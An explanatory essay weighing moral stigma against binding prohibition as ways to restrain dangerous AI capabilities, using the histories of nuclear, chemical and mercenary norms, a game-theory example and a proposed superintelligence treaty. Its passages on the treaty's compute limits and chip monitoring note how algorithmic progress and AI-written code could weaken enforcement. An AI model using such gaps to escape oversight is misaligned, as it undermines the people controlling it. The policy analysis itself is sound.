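# Stigmatising or Prohibiting Dangerous AI Capabilities: Which Restricts Their Use Better?

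## What it means to stigmatise a capability and to prohibit it

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do that could cause grave harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or choosing human targets. The two main ways to keep such a capability out of use are to stigmatise it, so that building or using it brings disgrace, and to prohibit it, so that building or using it breaks a binding rule. Campaigners have used both against particular weapons for more than a century, and most of the evidence on how well each works comes from those campaigns.

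In that record, states' restraint often does not match what the law requires. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. *The Nuclear Taboo*, by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, called this non-use "the single most important phenomenon of the nuclear age". For most of that time, no treaty banned the weapons outright. The first to do so, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, dates from July 2017 and took effect in January 2021, as VietnamPlus notes in *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. None of its 75 member countries has nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference in late 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

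Chemical weapons have nearly the opposite history, which Price and Tannenwald trace in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996). Delegates to the Hague Conference of 1899 banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, but armies used gas in the First World War. Governments renewed the ban in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but Italy used chemical weapons in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s. Syria joined the much stricter Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, found that a Syrian air force helicopter released a cylinder of chlorine over the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people (*OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*, The Brussels Times).

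The nuclear and chemical histories show that a weapon can go unused without a ban and that armies can use a banned one, so stigma and prohibition are worth considering separately. This doesn't establish that stigma works and law doesn't. Fear of retaliation explains part of the nuclear record, though how much has long been disputed. Chemical weapons also carry a heavy stigma, and Iraq did not admit to using them until the last year of its war.

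### Stigma

The usual starting point is the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1963 book *Stigma*, about people who live with disabilities, criminal records and other marks of difference. Goffman defined a stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that the attribute alone explains little, because what discredits one person may be ordinary in another. In some American jobs of the time, workers without a college degree hid the fact, while in others the few graduates hid their degrees. A stigma is therefore a relation between an attribute and what a particular audience expects.

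Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, broke the process into four components:

1. Labelling: people pick out a difference and give it a name.
2. Stereotyping: they tie the name to undesirable characteristics.
3. Separation: they set "them", who bear the label, apart from "us".
4. Status loss and discrimination: those who bear the label lose standing, and with it jobs, housing or other opportunities.

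In 1987, Link and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the effect of a label. Participants read a description of a person. The text called that person a former mental patient for a random half of participants and a former back-pain patient for the rest. The researchers also measured how dangerous each participant believed mental patients to be. This belief strongly predicted rejection of the former mental patient but was unrelated to reactions to the former back-pain patient. Participants in both groups held the stereotype, but they applied it only when the person was labelled a former mental patient.

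Link and Phelan add that it takes power to stigmatise, a condition campaigners easily overlook. Their example is a psychiatric ward where patients call certain clinicians "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. Every component of stigma is present on a small scale, yet the clinicians do not become a stigmatised group, because the patients control nothing that the clinicians need. Likewise, a campaign can stigmatise an AI developer only if the people who disapprove control something the developer needs, such as where engineers work, what customers buy or which firms receive investment.

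Stigma can attach to a thing, its owner or its maker. Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, observe that most writers speak of stigmatising nuclear weapons, and that supporters of those weapons prefer it that way. They think this misses the purpose, because weapons have no reputation to lose and a campaign that leaves their owners in good standing gives them no reason to disarm. That seems right about disarmament but less so about use. Tannenwald's nuclear taboo has only ever covered using nuclear weapons, not owning them, and governments have refrained from using them while keeping both their arsenals and their prestige. (A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not a law states it; a taboo is a norm so strong that people barely consider breaking it, whatever the gain.) For AI, the maker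 is often the most exposed to stigma, since a company has a name, employees and customers, while a capability is an abstraction and its users are mostly anonymous.

Stigma works only if the target cares what the audience thinks. Goffman observed that stigmatised people tend to share the standards by which others judge them. Those who don't share them live under what he called separate systems of honour, and the stigma doesn't trouble them much. Sauer and Reveraert apply this to the nuclear powers, whose leaders have often treated the bomb as a status symbol. Boris Johnson, as mayor of London, warned that giving up Britain's Trident missiles would turn the country into "a kind of military capon". Sauer and Reveraert conclude that as long as governments think like that, the disapproval of most of the world's states doesn't amount to a stigma. They also record the campaigners' reply that the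 nuclear powers already partly share the standard, since in 2010 these states endorsed a statement of deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear use. AI companies may also differ in how much they care about disapproval, since a capability that scandalises the general public may be a selling point for a company that sells only to a defence ministry.

### Prohibition

A prohibition is a binding legal rule, national or international, that forbids people from developing, possessing or using something. It has five parts, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example because its drafters worked carefully on all of them.

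A prohibition must define what it bans. The 1899 declaration named asphyxiating shells, and the German army opened its gas war in the First World War with chlorine released from cylinders. The Convention's drafters instead defined chemical weapons by purpose. States may still make and use toxic chemicals for industrial, agricultural, medical, research and protective purposes, according to a summary on the legal database Indian Kanoon. A water-treatment plant can therefore use chlorine lawfully, even though the same substance is a chemical weapon when dropped on a town.

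Article I, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces in *CWC Treaty Article I*, prohibits developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring and using chemical weapons. It also prohibits military preparations to use them and helping anyone else do any of this.

The rule must also bind someone. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and sometimes only under certain conditions. The 1899 declaration applied only in wars between its members and lapsed once a non-member entered the fighting. A treaty binds companies and individuals mainly through the national laws that member states pass to carry it out. Those laws matter a great deal for AI because private firms build most of the leading systems.

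The Convention is most ambitious about detection. Each member must declare its holdings within 30 days, and members have accepted challenge inspections "any time, anywhere" with no right of refusal, in the words of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Even these measures can fall far short, as they did in Syria. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents on joining, and the declared stock left the country in 2014. Inspectors got proper access only after the Assad government fell. In May 2026, well over a year after its fall, they found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets that it had never declared, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Of the 26 questions about the original declaration, 19 remain unresolved.

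Last, there must be a penalty. By January 2026 OPCW investigators had named the perpetrators in seven cases of chemical weapons use in Syria. The country lost some of its rights and privileges under the Convention in 2021, and the European Union has imposed sanctions on officials and scientists linked to the weapons programme. These penalties are real, but modest for a government fighting for survival.

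Many documents, including pledges and voluntary codes, look like prohibitions but lack most of these parts. A pledge is a public promise, and a voluntary code is a set of rules that an organisation writes for itself and may change. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, counted seven international initiatives on military AI. Two of the best known are the call to action from a summit on responsible military AI and a political declaration sponsored by the United States. Critics complained that both asked for "responsible" AI without defining it, so they lacked even a clear object. Sweijs and Romansky think such texts can still matter because a shared expectation may later become law. They say an expectation spreads more easily when key actors are willing to adopt it and others can verify and enforce it. They also warn of "norm signalling",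 in which a government signs up for the sake of its reputation and changes nothing.

The legal distinction between a law and a pledge is clear, but their effects can be similar. A law that nobody can check compliance with restrains people little more than a promise does, while breaking a promise publicly can do real damage to someone who depends on the audience's approval. Stigma also depends on detection. Goffman distinguished the discredited, whose mark everyone can see, from the discreditable, who would lose standing if others found out. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous capability secret is discreditable, and it won't face disapproval until someone reveals the capability.

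### Research, possession, sale and use

"Banning" a capability can mean restricting research, possession, sale or use, and much disagreement comes from people who have different activities in mind. For an AI system, research covers training a model and testing what it can do. Possession means holding the trained model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers. Sale includes both selling that file and charging for access to the model over the internet. Use is what people do with the model.

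Weapons rules differ in which activities they restrict. The nuclear taboo restrains only the use of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states possess them for the time being and denies them to its other members. The 2017 ban treaty covers every stage from development to use, as well as threats of use. Sweijs and Romansky want rules for military AI to cover a similar range of stages, from production to battlefield use.

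Restricting early stages gives more protection, because a weapon that nobody has built cannot be used. But it also blocks the harmless things the same work might have produced. In AI, defensive research can also look identical to dangerous research, because testers who want to find out whether a model could help a poisoner have to try to get that help from it. Restrictions on use avoid most of these problems, but they leave the capability in existence and depend on catching each misuse as it happens.

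### Why AI strains both instruments

Three properties of today's AI set it apart from the weapons in the historical record.

AI is general-purpose, meaning that one system does many different tasks and serves both harmless and harmful ends. Its benefits are diffuse, spread over so many people and activities that a restriction takes something from almost everyone, just as a lower speed limit on every road takes a few minutes a day from each driver. Its use is also continuous, since people turn to it daily, whereas a nuclear strike is a rare event that the whole world notices.

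Both prohibition and stigma are difficult to apply to AI capabilities. Defining a prohibition by purpose works tolerably for chemicals, because inspectors can count and trace them, but often only the user knows the purpose of a question typed into a chatbot. Link and Phelan's third component of stigma, separating "us" from "them", is difficult when more than a billion people now use AI. Campaigners might avoid this problem by stigmatising one narrow capability rather than the general system, provided that the public can tell the two apart.

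### Four combinations and four views

Stigma and law are independent enough that there are real cases of every combination of strong and weak. In the table, law counts as strong where a binding rule names the object and forbids its use in war, and stigma where governments would be ashamed to be caught using it.

| | Strong law | Weak law |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong stigma** | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons before the 2017 ban treaty |
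| **Weak stigma** | Expanding bullets | Artillery shells |

Expanding bullets are the most debatable entry. The Hague Conference of 1899 banned their use in war, and the ban has lasted without inspectors. Police forces and hunters use the same bullets openly, so any stigma applies only to their use in war. Price and Tannenwald give artillery shells as an example of an uncontroversial weapon, although shells have killed far more people than gas.

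A weapon's status can change over time, and either the stigma or the prohibition can come first. In 1945 no law forbade the atomic bomb and most Americans supported its use on Japan, which put it in the same category as artillery shells. The stigma developed years later, and a treaty banning the bomb followed decades after that. Gas was banned before it was stigmatised, and Price and Tannenwald think the early ban is the main reason the stigma took hold.

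People who want to restrict dangerous AI capabilities disagree about which to reach for, and their positions come down to four:

1. Moral stigma restrains more than law does, because people who find an act unthinkable need no inspector to stop them.
2. Only enforceable law will restrain AI developers, because a firm that holds back out of shame loses ground to one that feels none.
3. A ban treaty is worth having even if the most powerful states refuse to sign, because the treaty itself creates the stigma that later changes their conduct.
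4. Both instruments should aim at particular uses of AI and leave capabilities alone, because a general-purpose system has no separate dangerous part to disgrace or outlaw.

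## The case that moral stigma restrains more than law

Proponents of stigma think moral disgust can prevent most of what a law would prevent. People who find an act shameful avoid it even when nobody is watching, and may well report a colleague who does it. On this view, laws mostly formalise a judgement the public has already reached, and a law is easy to evade if the public doesn't share its judgement.

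### How a moral backlash could slow AI

The fullest version of this argument for AI comes from the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. In 2023 he considered how likely anyone was to build, by 2043, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He thought most forecasters focused on the technical difficulty and assumed that money and talent would keep flowing in, but he expected that flow to be vulnerable. Mass unemployment among professionals, sexual chatbots that imitate real people, or an assassination by drone could each connect a real AI system to fears people already had from science fiction. He argued that the resulting backlash could slow AI more than even a draconian formal moratorium, acting through four chokepoints: talent, funding, suppliers and law.

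The stigma on talent that Miller has in mind would lead friends, spouses and landlords to treat AI researchers roughly as they now treat convicted sex offenders. He thinks AI researchers would be unusually easy to drive out because they are used to admiration and could earn a good living in video games or cybersecurity. People who study the genetics of behaviour, by contrast, have faced hostility for decades, and those who remain can stand it. The resignations and boycotts that AI companies faced in 2026 were far milder, so nobody has seen a stigma as severe as Miller describes drive researchers out of AI.

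Funding would suffer because many investors already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling, and could avoid AI too. Miller also thinks disgust spreads by contact, so a small AI laboratory would disgrace the large listed company that owns it. Some investors would sell their shares, and the falling price would lead others to sell. The parent company would then have to get rid of the laboratory or wait for a takeover by new owners who would.

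The stigma would also spread to the firms that supply AI developers with chips, cloud computing, legal advice, banking and even catering. Each would have a reason to refuse the developers as customers, as some firms already refuse cannabis shops and arms dealers.

Miller thinks global regulation of AI is probably impossible without global stigma, because legislators struggle to ban something the public thinks harmless but find it easy once the public is disgusted. Stigma would also lead ordinary people to do much of the enforcement. A government trying to find secret AGI projects on its own would have to watch everybody's computers. If most people thought such projects evil, they would watch their own friends, relatives and colleagues, and report them as they would report a human trafficker. Prosecutors could then apply existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment, to AGI research.

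AI developers need all four chokepoints and other people control them, which is the condition Link and Phelan set for stigma to have any force. The part about law looks weakest. Miller cites the horrors of the First World War as having made chemical weapons easy to ban, but the first ban on gas came before both the war and the stigma. Volunteer monitors can also report only what they can recognise, and although an engineer in a laboratory may know what a training run is for, the data centre's neighbours won't.

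In 2023 Miller took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but by 2025 he was calling for one. He urged people who fear AGI to condemn those who lead, fund, staff and defend the industry, including safety researchers at the companies. His main reason was that when critics of AI discuss extinction politely, the public concludes that they don't mean it, because parents who believe someone is endangering their children denounce that person. Miller would offer a way back to anyone who left and blew the whistle on a former employer.

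Even people who shared Miller's fears objected. Some would call the work evil but not the workers, because a person branded as evil has little room to change course gradually, and an accuser who turns out to be wrong can't easily undo the damage. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the intended targets, doubted that the tactic would work and said that the comparisons with Nazi officials in the discussion made conversation less attractive. Miller answered that a decade of friendly dialogue had not slowed the companies. Goffman's observation about separate systems of honour applies here, because a researcher who believes that the job makes AI safer doesn't accept the standard by which Miller condemns it. Such a person might still give in if friends, investors and suppliers accepted that standard.

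### A taboo that its most powerful target opposed

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how the taboo on using nuclear weapons arose, partly against the wishes of the United States. Her account is the best historical support for Miller's view, because the taboo restrained leaders who didn't share it.

Nuclear weapons carried little stigma in 1945. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings, and the US Air Force planned to drop more atomic bombs on enemy cities in any future war. President Harry Truman nevertheless treated the weapon as different in kind. He kept it out of military hands and, in 1946, gave custody to a civilian commission. In 1948 a UN commission grouped atomic bombs with lethal chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. This allowed people to condemn nuclear weapons as a class,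 whatever the size of a particular bomb.

Mass protest followed in the 1950s. A communist-led peace council launched a petition in 1950 that 500 million people signed. Hydrogen bomb tests in the middle of the decade spread fallout around the world, and the discovery of radioactive strontium in milk products and animal bones gave people far from any war a reason to worry. Churches, students, housewives and prominent scientists joined the campaign. Tannenwald thinks one of their main achievements was getting people to see the bomb less as a very large explosive and more as a poison. In the mid-1950s, American polls began to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first, well before most leaders considered a no-first-use policy.

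In 1953 the US State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" on atomic weapons, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that they had to find some way to remove the taboo. The Eisenhower administration then tried to have small nuclear weapons treated as conventional. Military planners included them in their plans as ordinary munitions, while Dulles argued in public that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. By the end of the decade the effort had failed. Dulles conceded in 1957 that world opinion would not yet accept nuclear weapons in local wars, and Eisenhower remarked the following year that the new thermonuclear weapons were less powerful than world opinion.

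Both men gave way because they needed voters and allies who held the taboo, though neither had come to share it. According to Tannenwald, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger were in the same position during the Vietnam War. This adds an important point to Goffman's account, which is that a stigma can restrain people who feel no shame, provided they depend on others who would.

Governments as well as campaigners helped build the stigma against nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union regularly proposed bans on nuclear use while it built its own bombs, because a stigma would hurt the side that relied on the weapons more. From 1961 the non-aligned countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions against nuclear use, which forced the nuclear powers to keep defending their policies. Every crisis that ended without a nuclear strike also strengthened the expectation that the next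 one would end without one. Luck played a part too. Tannenwald suggests that the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

The nuclear taboo covers only first use, and while it was forming, the United States built a huge arsenal and moved many tactical weapons to Europe. A similar stigma on AI might deter companies and governments from particular acts but leave them free to build systems capable of those acts, which is much less than Miller hopes for.

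The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that morality had much to do with the non-use of nuclear weapons. He thinks leaders held back out of prudence, including worry about the precedent they would set, and that "tradition" describes the result better than "taboo". Tannenwald replies that the leaders themselves talked of a taboo and felt constrained by it, and that it had begun to form before the superpowers reached a nuclear stalemate in the 1960s. Her point about timing is more persuasive, because politicians can call something a taboo when they mean only that it would be unpopular. Later researchers used survey experiments to test how far ordinary people would hold to the taboo under pressure.

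### A strong norm with a law that hardly works

Fear of retaliation will always make it hard to tell how much stigma restrains the use of nuclear weapons. The use of mercenaries is a better test of stigma, because a government that hires them risks no comparable retaliation and the international law against them is too poor to explain much restraint.

In Percy's book *Mercenaries* (2007), the political scientist Sarah Percy describes two moral objections behind the norm. Mercenaries use force outside legitimate control, and they fight for selfish, financial reasons. States had made little use of them for almost a century when they reappeared in Africa's wars of decolonisation in the 1960s. Governments responded by writing their disapproval into law, chiefly in Article 47 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Lorenz Rubner and Lisa Cohen set out its definition in Völkerrechtsblog's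 *(Don’t) Call ‘Em Mercenaries* (2022). To count as a mercenary, a person must meet all six of these conditions:

1. be a special recruit for an international armed conflict;
2. take part in the fighting;
3. fight for financial gain, with a promise of substantially more pay than comparable soldiers receive;
4. be neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory that a party occupies;
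5. not belong to the armed forces of a party;
6. not be there on official military duty for any state.

A fighter must meet every condition in the legal definition to count as a mercenary, so a government can exempt the mercenaries it hires by enrolling them in its own army. Lawyers have long joked about how easy the definition is to evade.

Percy argues, in an abstract for the University of Alberta's *Subaltern Voices Series* (2007), that the law against mercenaries is ineffective because states tried to write their objections to mercenaries into its definition. She cites the drafting records, which show that states knew exactly what they found objectionable, and rejects the suspicion that governments wanted a useless law so that they could go on hiring. The definition described what people disliked well, but it was a bad legal test because a court can't easily prove that someone fought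 for money. Nobody has ever used the law to control mercenaries, and Percy thinks nobody could. Her article *Mercenaries* (2007) adds that states' commitment to the norm was itself an obstacle, because it kept them from making the adjustments that effective law required.

With so little law in force, any restraint must have come mostly from elsewhere. Two companies tested this in the 1990s. Angola hired Executive Outcomes, a South African firm, to recapture oilfields from rebels, and Sierra Leone hired it when a rebel force notorious for cutting off people's limbs had come within twenty kilometres of the capital. Sandline, a similar firm, worked in Sierra Leone and Papua New Guinea. Both firms used the enrolment loophole. States had begun discussing a UN convention on mercenaries in 1980, but it had the same flaws and did not come into force until 2001.

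Yet both companies disappeared. Percy (2012), in *Regulating the private security industry*, attributes this partly to international distaste for the open sale of combat. Sandline's head, Tim Spicer, later founded Aegis, which he designed to avoid combat, and firms of its kind called themselves private security companies to distance themselves from their predecessors. The law that failed to reach the earlier firms can't have caused the change, so disapproval is a likely cause. Disapproval wasn't the only cause, since South Africa passed its own law restricting military work abroad in 1998, shortly before Executive Outcomes closed. Sandline operated from London, so its history is better evidence of the effect of stigma.

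The restraint did not last everywhere. Petersohn, in *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force*, found eleven contracts for combat services between 2013 and 2019, nine of which involved Russia or the United Arab Emirates. There was no great outcry, and no government campaigned to change the norm against mercenaries. Petersohn explains this with game theory. Most states do better by complying with the norm, while a few gain more from hiring fighters. When one of the few breaks the norm, the other states must either punish it, which is expensive, or openly let it pass, which damages their own reputations. Both groups therefore prefer to pretend that nobody has broken the norm.

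Scholars disagree about whether the norm against mercenaries survives. Some say it is dead or dying. *Why norms rarely die* argues that the norm itself survives while compliance rises and falls and states carve out exceptions. Governments' secrecy about using mercenaries supports this view, since they would not need to disguise conduct that carried no disgrace. But a norm protects few people if it mainly leads governments to disguise their violations. The mercenary record suggests that stigma can quickly drive respectable firms out of a trade but does much less to stop governments willing to break the norm in secret.

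### Technologies that people have left alone

Stigma has also held back potentially lucrative civilian technologies. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, looks for such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It counts cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held off because it would harm others.

Stigma has been the main restraint on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have nonetheless prevented most of the research. Scientists hardly discussed the idea for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006 (the date given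 in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*). Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. One prestigious insider had been enough to end the taboo on discussion, although opposition to experiments continued.

Rules played a larger part in two further cases. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety regulation raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Ethics boards have kept researchers from deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, a method that might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts concludes that social norms are especially strong when they back enforceable regulation. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would lose its standing among doctors as well as its chance of approval. This conclusion is more modest than Miller's and fits the evidence better.

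Defenders of stigma most often cite human reproductive cloning. After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, but some people thought the technology unstoppable. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, quotes Richard Seed, who said in 1998 that if he didn't clone a human, someone else would. Nobody is known to have done so. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* reports that cloning to produce children is on no respectable research agenda and is overwhelmingly unpopular in polls. Many countries also ban it, so law is partly responsible for the restraint. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it telling that countries have barely pursued cloning or the genetic manipulation of humans even though they never explicitly agreed to hold back.

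Critics reply that no rich company raced to clone people, while several are racing to build AGI, which would bring a much larger payoff sooner. Once somebody has trained such a system, anyone with its weights and the hardware can copy it, so a single defector might be enough to defeat the stigma. AI also runs on chips that people use for video games, and few people object to chatbots as strongly as they object to human cloning.

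At least one company was interested in human cloning. In December 2015 the Chinese firm Boyalife was building a factory in Tianjin to clone up to a million cows a year. Its chief executive, Xu Xiaochun, told the news agency AFP that the technology to clone humans already existed and that the firm was holding back because of the possible public reaction (*China 'clone factory' scientist eyes human replication*, 2015). Earlier that year, the founder of Boyalife's South Korean partner, Sooam, had said that it would locate a joint venture in China because Korean law prohibited the use of human eggs. Korean law had therefore sent the plans abroad, and by Xu's account fear of the public reaction held them back in China. His account is not strong evidence. A specialist at the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences called Boyalife's claims about its operations implausible, and Xu's remark about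 what the firm could do "if this is allowed" suggests that he was thinking of permission as well as reputation.

Stigma helps explain why rich cloning companies never appeared. Investors and ambitious scientists stay out of a field that would disgrace them, so no industry grows up to defend it. This makes cloning a real success for stigma, but AI is different because its industry already exists. AI Impacts similarly argues that the taboo on geoengineering took hold in a young field, whereas many people have already invested their careers in AI.

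Nuclear weapons are the better precedent for a stigma that defeated an established interest. The US government had the bombs, a military doctrine that relied on them and a publicity campaign to make them respectable, and it still couldn't make their use acceptable. Eugenics also had many respectable admirers before the Nazis discredited it. In both cases people had seen terrible harm and could say what had caused it.

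## The case that only enforceable law will restrain AI developers

Eisenhower and Dulles gave up trying to make nuclear weapons acceptable because they needed the support of voters and allies who considered them taboo. AI developers depend on different people in different countries, so disapproval that would severely damage one developer may barely affect its rival. Supporters of enforceable law therefore argue that developers in a race can safely hold back only when a rule binds all of them and somebody checks that they obey it.

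In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging a slower pace, and his counterparts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That month the heads of the main companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, but they have kept working on more advanced models, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The major laboratories carried on regardless, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), which opposes any ban.

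### A race between two developers

An example with made-up numbers shows why two developers, A and B, might build even if both would rather wait. A higher number means a better outcome for that developer.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A builds** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by building, whatever B does. If B refrains, A gets 5 by building instead of 3, and if B builds, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

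Now suppose that building carries a penalty. A lone builder gets 5 minus the penalty, which is less than 3 if the penalty is above 2. A developer that builds alongside its rival gets 1 minus the penalty, which is less than 0 if the penalty is above 1. Any penalty above 2 therefore deters both developers, and each gets 3. A penalty between 1 and 2 deters only one of them. At 1.5, a lone builder gets 3.5, which still beats 3, but a developer that joins a rival already building gets −0.5, which is worse than 0. A moderate penalty could therefore leave a single developer with the dangerous system.

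The penalty could be a fine or a loss of reputation. A stigma that reduced both developers' payoffs by 3 would work as well as a law. But if the stigma affects only A, A would get 2 by building alone and −2 by building alongside B, so it refrains whatever B does. B faces no penalty, so it builds and gets 5, while A gets 0. A law that fines A 3 and doesn't reach B has the same result.

The example therefore supports even coverage. Supporters of law think that only governments can provide it, because they can fine or close a company whose staff and customers feel no shame. Miller's chokepoints are a partial counterexample, since a chip supplier that refused to serve any AI developer would burden all of them.

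Enforcement matters as much as the size of the penalty. A developer will discount a penalty by its chances of escaping it, so a penalty of 10 that falls on one in ten developers who build a dangerous capability amounts to only 1 on average. Real developers also choose repeatedly whether to build, so each has a reason to refrain as long as its rival does. This mutual restraint could survive without any law, but only if each developer could see what the other was training.

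In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that policies should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The reply was self-serving, but the two-developer example supports its point.

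The same problem arises between countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

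### Proposals for a ban

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, covered the Statement in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists early signatories as politically far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security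 adviser. The Statement doesn't include a draft law or specify who would check compliance or what the penalty would be.

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to settle those questions. Each member would agree not to develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and would stop anyone else from doing so on its territory. Because nobody knows how close a given advance would bring developers to superintelligence, the treaty also forbids activities that make material progress towards it.

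The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by industry standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so no developer could lawfully train a comparable model the same way. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

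Inspectors could check compliance with these limits because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies make them. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

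A limit on computing would become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Its drafters think inspectors could enforce this ban through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because by December 2026 the leading models were writing their developers' internal code, and interviews with staff reveal less when machines do more of the work.

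The United States and China would lead the coalition and run its executive council. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. They could impose sanctions on a country building superintelligence and, if those failed, use other means to disrupt the project. In the two-developer example, these measures are meant to impose a penalty above 2 on developers that never agreed to the rule.

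Groups such as ControlAI campaign for an international ban on superintelligence, and one possible route to a treaty begins with a single country. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that Britain should prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then recruit other states, which it could do without waiting for the great powers. He thinks Britain's AI Security Institute can't enforce a prohibition because it tests companies' models only with their consent. A British ban would do little to slow the race at first, since most leading developers are American or Chinese, so its value would depend on other states following.

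A badly drafted ban might achieve very little. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* compares AI developers with multinational companies that obey the letter of tax law and still avoid perhaps 80 per cent of the tax it was meant to collect. Society can tolerate that in taxation, but a ban on something that could cause human extinction has to work almost every time. The two-developer example gives a rough idea of the difficulty. If a builder has an 80 per cent chance of escaping the penalty, the penalty must exceed 10 for the expected penalty to exceed 2, and 10 is twice what a lone builder gains.

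The essay's example of a weak ban is the European Union's AI Act. Its list of prohibited practices forbids companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those that score citizens on their social behaviour, but lets companies build them internally. The main penalty is a fine, which a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business. Nuclear agreements, by contrast, rely on quantities that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

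### US law in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal law restraining the development of advanced AI. The September accord relies mainly on internal and external auditors, and the White House had given developers until 31 December to hire the external ones. A coalition of advocacy groups had already told the Senate that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding standards set by the government.

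*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three main proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
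| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
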